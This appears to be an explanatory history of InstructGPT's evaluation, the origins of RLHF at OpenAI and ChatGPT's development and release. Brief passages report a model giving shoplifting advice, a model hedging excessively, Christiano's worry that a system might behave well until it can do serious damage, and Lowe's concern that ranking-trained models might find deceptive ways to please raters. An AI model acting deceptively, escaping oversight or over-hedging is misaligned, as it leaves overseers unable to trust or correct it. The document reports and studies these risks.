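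The researchers think the main reason was the choice of tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and questions with short answers. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The FLAN and T0 models might well have won on a different set of prompts, so the result is mainly evidence that the training tasks should resemble the tasks people use the model for.

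In direct comparisons, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN result allows a rough check of the Bradley–Terry model. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time and FLAN beat the SFT model 29.8% of the time, so the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87% of the time. The actual rate was lower, so win rates against a shared opponent are a better guide to how models rank than to how far apart they are.

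### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

Some of the customers' tasks, such as summarising a text, required answers based only on information in the prompt. On these tasks, labellers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. These rates measure faithfulness to a given text, so a model could do well on them and still get facts about the world wrong.

To test truthfulness, the researchers used TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic scorer rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's. However, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, who had helped create the test, pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the improvement. Human raters found a small but statistically significant improvement, except at 1.3 billion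 parameters, where InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3. The first version of the paper says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, while the NeurIPS version says only "more often".

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and had an automatic tool score the continuations. The average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher means more toxic, depended on the instruction that came first:

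| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic output. The simplest explanation is that training had made it better at following both kinds of instruction. Human raters confirmed the results for the first two rows. They found the SFT model the least toxic but also liked its continuations least, perhaps because many were very short or broken.

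The tests of bias used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model with no bias should give both sentences the same probability. With no instruction, InstructGPT scored almost the same as GPT-3. With an instruction to be respectful, it gave the two sentences more unequal probabilities than GPT-3 did, which counts as more bias. But the researchers noticed that the probabilities seemed more unequal whether or not the likelier sentence matched a stereotype, so the score may partly reflect confidence instead of prejudice.

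### Faults that labellers rewarded

Some of InstructGPT's faults can be traced to the labellers' instructions, which during training put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee, while GPT-3 just listed more questions, including how to get away with murder. Ouyang and colleagues say that following harmful instructions is perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They had considered training the models to refuse such instructions, but worried that the models would also refuse harmless requests, and left the problem for later work.

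InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several factors that might matter. The researchers suspect this happened because they told labellers to reward humility about what a model knows. If so, the reward model learned that preference and PPO training exaggerated it.

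Another weakness was that InstructGPT could accept a false assumption in a question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that eating them helps the brain come out of its altered state. The weakness probably arose because few training prompts contained false assumptions, so labellers had little chance to reward answers that challenged them.

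### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as people want. They worried that developers might prefer a more capable model without such training.

These are the 175-billion-parameter models' scores on four public tests, without worked examples in the prompt. The HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct choices, and the other three scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer. Higher is better on all four.

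| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

PPO alone caused large losses in reading comprehension and translation. Mixing the original training text into PPO recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It hardly helped on DROP, where most of the loss had already appeared in the SFT model. The abstract's description of the remaining losses as "minimal" understates the result on DROP, where the score fell by almost half.

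Part of that fall may be due to the format of the answers. With a few worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP, close to GPT-3's 35.3, and matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2. A model that has learned to write full, helpful sentences will lose marks on a test that expects a two-word answer, and the examples show it how to format its answer.

The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to keep the policy closer to its starting point, using GPT-3 as the reference model. Even with β at 2, 100 times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, which cover a much narrower range than the original training text, so it does little to preserve abilities that those prompts don't require.

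The repair doubled the training time, and the researchers warned that it could bring back undesirable behavior from the original training text. It also became less effective with further training. When they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below.

### The cost of training

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9, and InstructGPT's training with PPO took 60. Together, the SFT and PPO training used about 1.8% as much computing as training GPT-3.

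On the customers' tasks, this small addition raised labellers' ratings more than making the model 100 times larger did. The researchers concluded that human feedback was then a better investment than bigger models. The comparison covers computing but not labellers' pay. They say the data and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but they give no amount.

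OpenAI also argued that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used too little computing and data to teach the model much that was new. This fits the formula for the best policy, which only changes the probabilities of outputs that the starting model could already write. It also fits the code question that GPT-3 answered about half the time. But the size of a training run is weak evidence about what a model learned from it, and OpenAI did not test the idea directly in the study.

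### Code and other languages

InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that its training had barely covered. Software classified about 96% of the training data as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or more. Labellers usually skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked, and none of the labellers were programmers, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), a report of a talk by Ouyang. Yet the model could answer questions about code and often followed instructions in other languages.

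The evidence for this is a few examples that the researchers picked to illustrate it, with no measured success rate. The answers are also imperfect. InstructGPT wrote the French story about a time-travelling frog that GPT-3 had failed to write, but the frog crosses the Roman forum on its way to ancient Greece. Given the same request in Swedish, it wrote the story in English but called the frog a "groda", the Swedish word. Its explanation of the list in the code was not quite correct.

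The base model had already learned a good deal of French and programming from the internet, so the new behaviour was to treat a French sentence as a request. The later training also included some French, since its data had a few prompts in at least 20 languages other than English. Ouyang and colleagues still found the result encouraging, because having people supervise a model on every task would be too expensive.

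It is also unclear which part of the training was responsible. The examples compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, so the demonstrations alone might have had the same effect. When the interviewer at the talk asked whether the method was responsible, Ouyang was unsure and guessed that it was the variety of customers' requests. Andresen wrote the report for Scale AI, which had supplied some of the labellers and had an interest in promoting human feedback, but Ouyang's guess does not single out reinforcement learning.

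### How fair the test was

The test prompts came from users of early instruction-following models, who naturally wrote plain instructions. This put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, many of which set up a pattern for it to continue. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. The choice of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain InstructGPT's advantage.

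The labellers who judged the models came from the same group that had produced the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their personal tastes. To test this, the researchers hired new labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the remaining group. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choices nearly as well as another labeller would have.

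These checks show that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of particular labellers. They are less useful for detecting habits that most labellers share, because the new labellers came from the same two companies. One such habit may be a preference for longer answers. Labellers in the 2020 study tended to prefer longer summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues report no adjustment for the length of InstructGPT's answers.

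For the final evaluation, labellers were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, whereas during training they had put helpfulness first. InstructGPT therefore won under a standard it had not been directly trained to meet. But labellers still had to guess what each customer had wanted, without knowing where the answer would be used. To save money, OpenAI had most of the training comparisons judged by only one labeller each, so the data could not show where labellers disagreed.

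### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues were unusually direct about whose preferences shaped the model. They pointed to the labellers, who were mostly English-speaking, and to themselves, since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The screening test increased the researchers' influence by selecting labellers who already agreed with them.

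Customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined which tasks it was trained on, but they were not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, so the group was weighted towards people in those employees' networks. What customers want may also differ from what is good for the people who use their products. The researchers give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible.

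The InstructGPT paper did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and it expressed doubt that one model could satisfy everyone. It suggested training models that could adapt to the values of different groups, but this would leave open who decides which groups count. In the interview with Arize, Lowe described the existing arrangement as "our labelers plus us" and said OpenAI did not want to be a "moral dictator".

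## What the participants say about the years around GPT-3

InstructGPT began as a proposal in a Google Doc. Lowe told Arize that Christiano, then the manager of OpenAI's alignment team, wrote it. Ouyang recalled that some of the team had the idea as soon as OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020. Research papers seldom include this kind of detail, so the evidence comes mainly from the participants' later accounts, usually in long interviews and often after ChatGPT had made the work famous.

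### Christiano's history of the work

Christiano wrote the fullest account in January 2023. He had published his first post on the idea in 2015, and when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he thought it would make a worthwhile project. He considered using synthetic feedback, which consists of judgements produced by an algorithm, to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, convinced him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. The 2017 paper fits this recollection, since its experiments used both kinds of feedback, with the simulated judge as a benchmark for the human ones.

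Christiano wanted to move to language next. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who later created GPT-1, helped him build a prototype using LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), but it did not look promising enough to scale up. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, can look back directly at earlier tokens. Christiano places the prototype before the release of transformers, which Google researchers published in June 2017, the same month as the RLHF paper. His dates are therefore consistent only if the prototype was built shortly before then.

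He had planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious method, amplification, around the end of that year. He says both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic, and the publication dates support this. He had allowed a year or slightly less for the first, and 2.5 times that would end in autumn 2019. Ziegler and colleagues published their experiments on style and summaries that September. He had allowed 18 months for the second, and 2.5 times that is nearly four years, which would end in early 2021. The book-summary project, in which people judged text with the help of a model's smaller summaries, came out later that year.

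Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. According to Christiano, Irving was even more convinced than Christiano himself that language models were the most important place to study the problem. In 2018, Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because colleagues were developing GPT-2 at the same time. After the 2019 paper, Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. His team improved the summaries until the method seemed ready for use in products, and some members began using it that way. Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over the original team.

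Other sources support parts of this sequence. Filan (2021) says in the introduction to an interview with Christiano that Christiano ended up running OpenAI's language model alignment team. Clearer Thinking (2024) describes Irving as the former leader of OpenAI's "Reflection Team". The journalist Karen Hao writes in a book on OpenAI that Irving moved to DeepMind in October 2019, a month after the text paper.

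Machine-learning papers often list the senior researcher last, and the final author on these papers also changes much as Christiano's account would suggest. The table includes only the people who feature in this history, in the order the papers list them.

| Work | Published | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF in games and robotics | June 2017 | Christiano, Leike, Brown, Amodei |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Radford, Amodei, Sutskever |
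| RLHF for style and summaries | September 2019 | Brown, Radford, Amodei, Christiano, Irving |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Brown, Radford, Sutskever, Amodei |
| RLHF for Reddit summaries | September 2020 | Ouyang, Lowe, Radford, Amodei, Christiano |
| Book summaries | September 2021 | Ouyang, Lowe, Leike, Christiano |
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Ouyang, Schulman, Christiano, Leike, Lowe |

Tom Brown later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI. The author lists of the GPT and RLHF papers also overlap. Radford and Amodei each worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 and both of the early RLHF papers on text.

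### The safety motive

Christiano expected RLHF to fail eventually, and he worked on it partly for that reason. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was to have people evaluate an AI system's actions by their likely consequences, then train it to take actions they rate highly. But he thought people might be unable to judge the consequences, and that a system might behave well until it could do serious damage, then act too quickly for anyone to stop it.

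Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train an AI system on, so they had little interest in the deeper problems. The proposed remedies for those problems also relied on expensive judgements. He therefore wanted to get the basic method working, both to show that it was practical and to give people a reason to work on its flaws.

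Two of the proposed remedies were amplification and debate. In amplification, a person judges an AI system's answer with the help of the system's answers to smaller questions. In debate, two AI systems argue, and a person decides which made the more truthful and useful case.

Irving's slides for *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk on 24 April 2019, are the best evidence that the team held these views at the time. The job of his Reflection team was to use RLHF to learn what people want. On one slide, Irving warned that direct human feedback might fail for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Beyond human level, a person's prediction of how good an action is might no longer match how good it actually is. He proposed having AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

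In Irving's version of debate, two systems would take turns adding a sentence, for perhaps 20 to 100 sentences in total. The winner would gain a point and the loser would lose one. Irving explained why this might work with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a computation needs. Suppose the judge can do only a modest amount of checking (an amount that grows polynomially with the size of the question). If the debaters were perfect, the judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe that this class is much larger than what the judge could handle alone.

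Debate has an advantage because the judge sees only one line of argument. If debaters could choose among ten statements at each turn, a 20-turn debate could go 10^20 ways, but the judge would read only 20 statements. Each debater has an incentive to steer the argument towards the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge should not need to examine the rest.

Irving acknowledged gaps in this plan. He thought debate would probably work only if the judge's reasoning and morality were above some threshold, and that humans might be close to it. He called this mostly an educated guess, which Christiano shared. He also described a debate in which Alice argues that there are no black swans, since Bob would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is poor evidence if he is bad at searching, and the judge may not know how good he is. OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to study how people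 would perform as judges.

Neither method worked well with the models of the time. In an exchange below his 2023 account, Christiano says his big miscalculation was expecting debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. He says he was off by about a factor of 100. Amodei gave a similar explanation in an August 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He said that in 2018 he and his colleagues thought human feedback would not quite be enough and that debate and amplification would go further, but their models could not argue coherently enough for a person to judge between them. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Filan asked what had happened to debate, and Irving said he was still building up to it.

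The InstructGPT researchers had the same long-term concern. Ouyang told Arize that a contractor might take a very long time to evaluate a code review written by a model, or might be unable to do it. Lowe pointed out that a model trained on rankings learns to produce what sounds good to people, and that a more powerful model might find deceptive ways to do so. Ouyang also said the alignment team was mainly interested in making models do what people wanted, and that making them better was sometimes a side effect.

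### Amodei on the reason for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei has gone further and said that OpenAI built its large language models because of this work, most directly in a July 2025 interview with Alex Kantrowitz (2025). Kantrowitz suggested that Amodei had been well placed to make OpenAI safe, since he had run the GPT-3 project with half of the company's computing power. Amodei replied that this had been true for a time, while he and his colleagues were scaling up GPT-3, and that the original reason for building GPT-2 and GPT-3 had come out of their alignment research. He said they had tried RLHF on GPT-1 and it did not work, so they scaled up the models "in order to study these techniques".

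Amodei made much the same claim in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic recorded among its co-founders. He called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the earlier models weren't smart enough for it. Another co-founder added, and Amodei agreed, that the safety team Amodei started at OpenAI also studied scaling because its members wanted to forecast progress in AI and thought good forecasts would help people take safety seriously.

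Irving's 2019 slides confirm the second reason. They list a "Foresight" team within safety, whose job was to study how neural networks scale, to help predict whether and when artificial general intelligence might arrive. But the slides put natural language under "Capability", a separate branch from safety. This suggests that OpenAI didn't regard its language work as purely a safety project, though the slides show only part of the company's structure.

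Early evidence also supports the link with human feedback. In 2019, Amodei told Hao, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on". He wanted the model to be capable of a meaningful conversation about human values. This remark deserves more weight than the later interviews because he made it before GPT-3 existed and long before he had to explain his part in an AI boom. Hao reports that Amodei began working with Radford after GPT-1 because he wanted to use human feedback for more than simulated backflips and GPT-1 was too limited.

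The evidence is weaker for GPT-3. In Hao's account, its supporters had several motives. Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over other developers, and after GPT-2 he had come to think that larger language models might be the fastest route to artificial general intelligence. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to be as ambitious as possible. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 graphics processors, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once.

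The GPT-3 paper presents the model mainly as a test of whether greater size improves few-shot performance. Its limitations section mentions learning an objective from people, but only as one of several possible next steps.

Amodei also gave more than one reason in earlier interviews. In 2023, Patel asked him when it had become obvious that language was the right area to scale up. Amodei said that a model has to learn a lot to predict the next word, including arithmetic and what the characters in a story believe. He said GPT-1 had convinced him because a little fine-tuning let it do many other tasks. He did not mention human feedback in that answer. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he described GPT-2, GPT-3 and RLHF as parts of one programme that combined safety with scaling, and said that Sutskever and Radford had inspired it.

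The size of GPT-3 is another reason to doubt that RLHF was the whole motive. By September 2019, human feedback had changed the style of a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A year later, it improved summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than 1% of GPT-3's size. RLHF alone therefore did not require a model with 175 billion parameters. Debate and amplification are a better safety reason for building a model that large, because Christiano later estimated that they needed models much bigger than Curie.

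The wish to study human feedback plausibly helped start the work on GPT-2 and remained one of the reasons for GPT-3, but "the whole reason" is an overstatement. This account also supports an argument that Amodei often makes for Anthropic's existence, that safety research can't be separated from building powerful models. He may well hold that view because of what happened at OpenAI, but holding it also gives him a reason to remember the two as closely linked.

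### Schulman's arrival after GPT-3

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, joined the language teams after they had started using his algorithm. In an interview recorded before ChatGPT's release, he told Robin Chauhan that when he saw GPT-3 he was "blown away by how smart it was" and decided that the next task was to make language models useful.

Schulman's interest came from a problem in reinforcement learning. Few real tasks come with a score, as games do, so people have to judge the results. He thought GPT-3 had plenty of ability but was trained only to imitate text, and he saw a big opportunity to improve it by giving it the right objective.

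Schulman gave the same account after ChatGPT had become a success. Speaking to Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, he credited the early work to OpenAI's safety team, naming Christiano. He said the work had moved from games to summaries around the time GPT-3 finished training, which was when he "decided to jump on the bandwagon". Christiano likewise says that Schulman turned to language models after seeing how much better GPT-3 did than other kinds of model.

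Schulman's name first appears in this line of research on a December 2021 paper about WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and quote what it found. TalkRL's show notes list 18 authors, including Ouyang and Jeff Wu, who had both worked on the summaries, and Schulman, who is listed last. Schulman told Chauhan that the training method was fairly standard, adapted from the earlier work on human preferences.

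WebGPT also tackled the problem that Christiano and Irving cared about, since its human judges often knew nothing about the subject of a question. The model had to cite its sources so that the judges could check its claims against them. Schulman said the task would have been very hard for the judges without the citations. Even with them, comparing two answers could take half an hour, and the reward model learned only which one was better. The researchers also collected separate ratings for qualities such as coherence and accuracy, but Schulman found it frustrating that using these hardly improved the results.

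Schulman's account suggests that by 2020, people at OpenAI had two reasons to work on RLHF. Christiano and Irving saw it as a step towards supervising systems that people can't easily judge, while Schulman saw it as a way to make a capable model useful. Both reasons led to the same experiments, which may partly explain why the work kept growing after Irving, Amodei and Christiano had left.

### Who takes the credit

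The participants agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree more over who deserves credit. Amodei's website calls him "the co-inventor" of RLHF. He told Kantrowitz that he, Christiano and some of Anthropic's other co-founders had invented it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he included the original research on human preferences among the founders' past work.

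The 2017 paper has six authors. Amodei and Brown went on to co-found Anthropic, but three of the other four worked at DeepMind, and Amodei did not mention them to Kantrowitz. Christiano is the first author, which usually means he did the largest share of the work. The basic idea is older than the paper, as researchers had been training simple systems on comparisons since 2011. "Co-inventor" is a fair description of Amodei's part in applying the method to deep neural networks, if the word covers everyone on the paper. Christiano's more specific memory, that Amodei persuaded him to use real people, is better evidence of what Amodei contributed, because Christiano gains nothing by saying so.

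Christiano says that Lowe led the work on InstructGPT to put the method into production, and he does not mention writing the proposal himself. Lowe credits Christiano with writing it. Both statements are fairly reliable because each credits the other. Leike's role is also clear from his place on the papers and from Christiano's account.

### Confused dates and missing records

Amodei's dates for GPT-1 don't fit the public record. He told Fridman that he first saw its results in 2017. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that he had held his views on scaling since 2017 and that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote them down. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-1 until June 2018, though he may have seen early results inside the company in late 2017. He has probably merged two memories that were some months apart.

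Amodei's more important claim, that RLHF failed on GPT-1, could contain a similar mistake. Christiano describes a failure on LSTMs in 2017 and doesn't mention GPT-1. The team may have tried both, or Amodei may be misremembering the LSTM prototype as the better-known GPT-1. The 2019 paper doesn't settle this, because its experiments used only GPT-2.

The difference matters to the argument that OpenAI had to build bigger models. If RLHF failed on GPT-1, a transformer with about 117 million parameters, size is a natural explanation, since RLHF worked on a version of GPT-2 more than six times as large. If it failed only on LSTMs, the problem could have been their design, the amount of text they were trained on, or the training method, which the team was using on language for the first time. Christiano says only that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Without its results,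 nobody outside the team can tell how badly it did or why. Someone could find out from old code and training logs, but probably not from more interviews.

Even with perfect memories, the participants couldn't say what OpenAI would have done without the work on human feedback. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman had their own reasons for wanting a much larger model, and Christiano thinks Schulman would have moved to language models even without RLHF. Amodei and his colleagues can explain why they wanted GPT-3, but they can't know whether the others would have built it anyway, or how much later.

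## How ChatGPT was built and released, and what surprised its builders

Schulman's group at OpenAI built ChatGPT. OpenAI explained how the model was trained only in one short post, so most of what outsiders know comes from reporters and from interviews the builders gave between 2023 and 2026. These accounts differ on who decided to release the chatbot and why, but in all of them almost nobody at OpenAI expected it to become so popular.

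### From WebGPT to a chat model

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources. Schulman told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), that answering questions naturally leads to conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what an ambiguous question means. After the first version of WebGPT, it was clear to him that the next one should be conversational. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) gives a slightly different account, in which WebGPT already had a conversational interface and inspired the team to build a similar one for a newer model.

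That model was GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. The team soon found it was good at helping with code. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also wanted to use reinforcement learning to make its models easier to direct, and that a chatbot looked like a good candidate because conversation would supply constant human feedback.

Google had already described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman thought they were mainly for fun, like playing a character, and not much use for practical jobs such as reorganising someone's code. OpenAI's chatbot was supposed to do such jobs.

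At first the chatbot could also browse the web, but the team focused less on browsing once they saw how much the model already knew. The released version could not cite its sources, so its judges lacked the citations that had helped WebGPT's judges. In its ChatGPT launch post, OpenAI (2022) admitted that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", which made it hard to stop the model from giving plausible but false answers.

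### Training on conversations

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with small changes in how it collected the data. For supervised fine-tuning, labellers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could look at replies suggested by a model as they wrote. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, presumably by treating each instruction as a user's message and each answer as the reply.

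Besides saving time, the suggestions may have led to answers the model could imitate more easily. Schulman told Patel that a model has trouble matching text written entirely by people, even very good text. He said that anyone trying to copy ChatGPT without reinforcement learning should have people edit the model's own outputs over several rounds. OpenAI's post noted a related problem, which is that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what the labeller knows. If a labeller writes the correct date of an obscure battle and the model has never learned it, imitating that answer teaches the model to supply a date whether or not it knows one. A reply based on the model's own draft is less likely to teach this.

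To collect comparisons, OpenAI had labellers chat with the model. OpenAI then picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked labellers to rank them. The mathematics of the reward model stays the same, but the prompt x is now the whole conversation up to that point, and the output y is the next message. OpenAI trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times. InstructGPT had relied mostly on rankings of answers from models trained only on demonstrations, so ChatGPT probably learned more from rankings of its own recent outputs than InstructGPT did.

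Labellers judged one message at a time, and Schulman told Manke that the models learned to produce a single message that a human reader would approve of. Leike told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the assistant was supposed to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, but according to OpenAI's post, it usually guessed what the user meant. Judging messages singly may be one reason, because a guess can look like a complete answer before the conversation reaches the point where a question would prove useful.

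The switch to conversation also made the labellers' job clearer. According to Schulman, the task for the earlier instruction-following models was essentially to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which confused both the labellers and the model. People already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so it was easier to train a chat model to behave sensibly and have a consistent personality. The labellers also added their own preferences. Leike said that nobody had deliberately put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but the labellers ranked answers containing it highly.

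OpenAI's post included two sample conversations. In one, the user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then imagined the visit anyway. InstructGPT had also accepted a false premise earlier, when it explained why people should eat socks after meditating.

In the other sample, a user pastes in code that doesn't work. ChatGPT asks what the code is for and whether there is more of it, and the user replies that the problem seems to involve a channel, which passes data between parts of a program. ChatGPT then suggests that the code never closes the channel, although the code includes a line that closes it. OpenAI chose this conversation for the launch. It shows why the chat format is useful, since the user could narrow down the problem by replying, but it also contains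 the kind of plausible mistake that OpenAI warned about in the post.

The post doesn't give the number of labellers, conversations or comparisons, the size of the model or the strength of the KL penalty. It also includes no measurements comparing ChatGPT with other models. Liam Fedus, a researcher who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact", but outsiders cannot tell how big. Fedus also said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model. This can only be true of later InstructGPT models, because the one in the March 2022 paper started from GPT-3.

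### GPT-4 and the search for a narrower product

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before releasing the chatbot. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort at the time was its instruction-following models, which customers were already using, so researchers gave GPT-4 instruction-following training first. Schulman recalled that the results were sometimes amazing, though the model also invented facts and could produce "pretty unhinged outputs". The results were exciting enough that people "forgot about chat for a little while".

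Schulman told Manke that the chatbot's early testers were 30 or 40 of the team's friends and family, who "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". The Verge reported that there were about 50 testers. Fedus recalled that about 10% of them used the chatbot every day, which would be about five people, but two friends, both startup founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said that OpenAI had about 200 testers for ChatGPT and had to pay them to use it. The other accounts describe friends and family and do not mention payment, so Brockman may have been thinking of a different group or may have misremembered after almost four years. In early 2023, Schulman and Fedus told Heaven that the tests had been encouraging. All of these accounts would fit if most testers mildly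 approved of ChatGPT and a few used it heavily.

Brockman told Kahn that the testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. To avoid this problem, the team considered a product with an obvious purpose, such as a tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman wanted to keep the chatbot general. OpenAI also tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them.

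Forbes reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on specialised ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). It returned to the general chatbot in November, after the specialised ones failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. Brockman described the release to Kahn as almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Schulman's account doesn't include this interruption. He told Patel that the researchers developed the chat model further and combined the two sets of training data. The two accounts may both be right, since Forbes was reporting on the company's plans and Schulman was describing the research.

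### The decision to release it

Kevin Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times column, that in mid-November an executive gave staff two weeks to release a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5". This confused some employees, who had spent the year preparing GPT-4. OpenAI had planned to release that model in early 2023, along with chatbots for trying it out.

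The participants disagree about who decided to release it. Fedus and Christina Kim, another researcher on the project, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and that Altman also wanted an early release. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said that most people were against releasing the GPT-3.5 version and that he finally told them to do it.

Altman probably misremembers the dates. He thought the decision came shortly after Thanksgiving, 24 November, and recalled returning from a holiday to find the team ready to launch within a day. But Roose's sources, who spoke within about two months of the launch, said the announcement came 13 days before it, and The Verge reports that the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to prepare. Altman may be remembering the final approval, when he also rejected the name "Chat with GPT-3.5" and the team quickly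 settled on ChatGPT.

They also give different reasons. According to Roose, some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they thought feedback on an old model could improve the new one. Altman told Stratechery that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would have felt to the public almost like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, so he wanted people to try the interface first. Brockman wanted to test OpenAI's servers and software with real users before GPT-4 arrived. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the timing to OpenAI's fundraising, but the company said this was a coincidence.

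The reports that OpenAI feared rivals come from anonymous sources, but they deserve some weight because executives have good reason to leave that fear out of later interviews. The other reasons for the release are also plausible, and OpenAI's launch post mentions wanting feedback. None of these reasons required ChatGPT to become widely popular, and a few tens of thousands of users would have been enough to collect feedback and test the servers.

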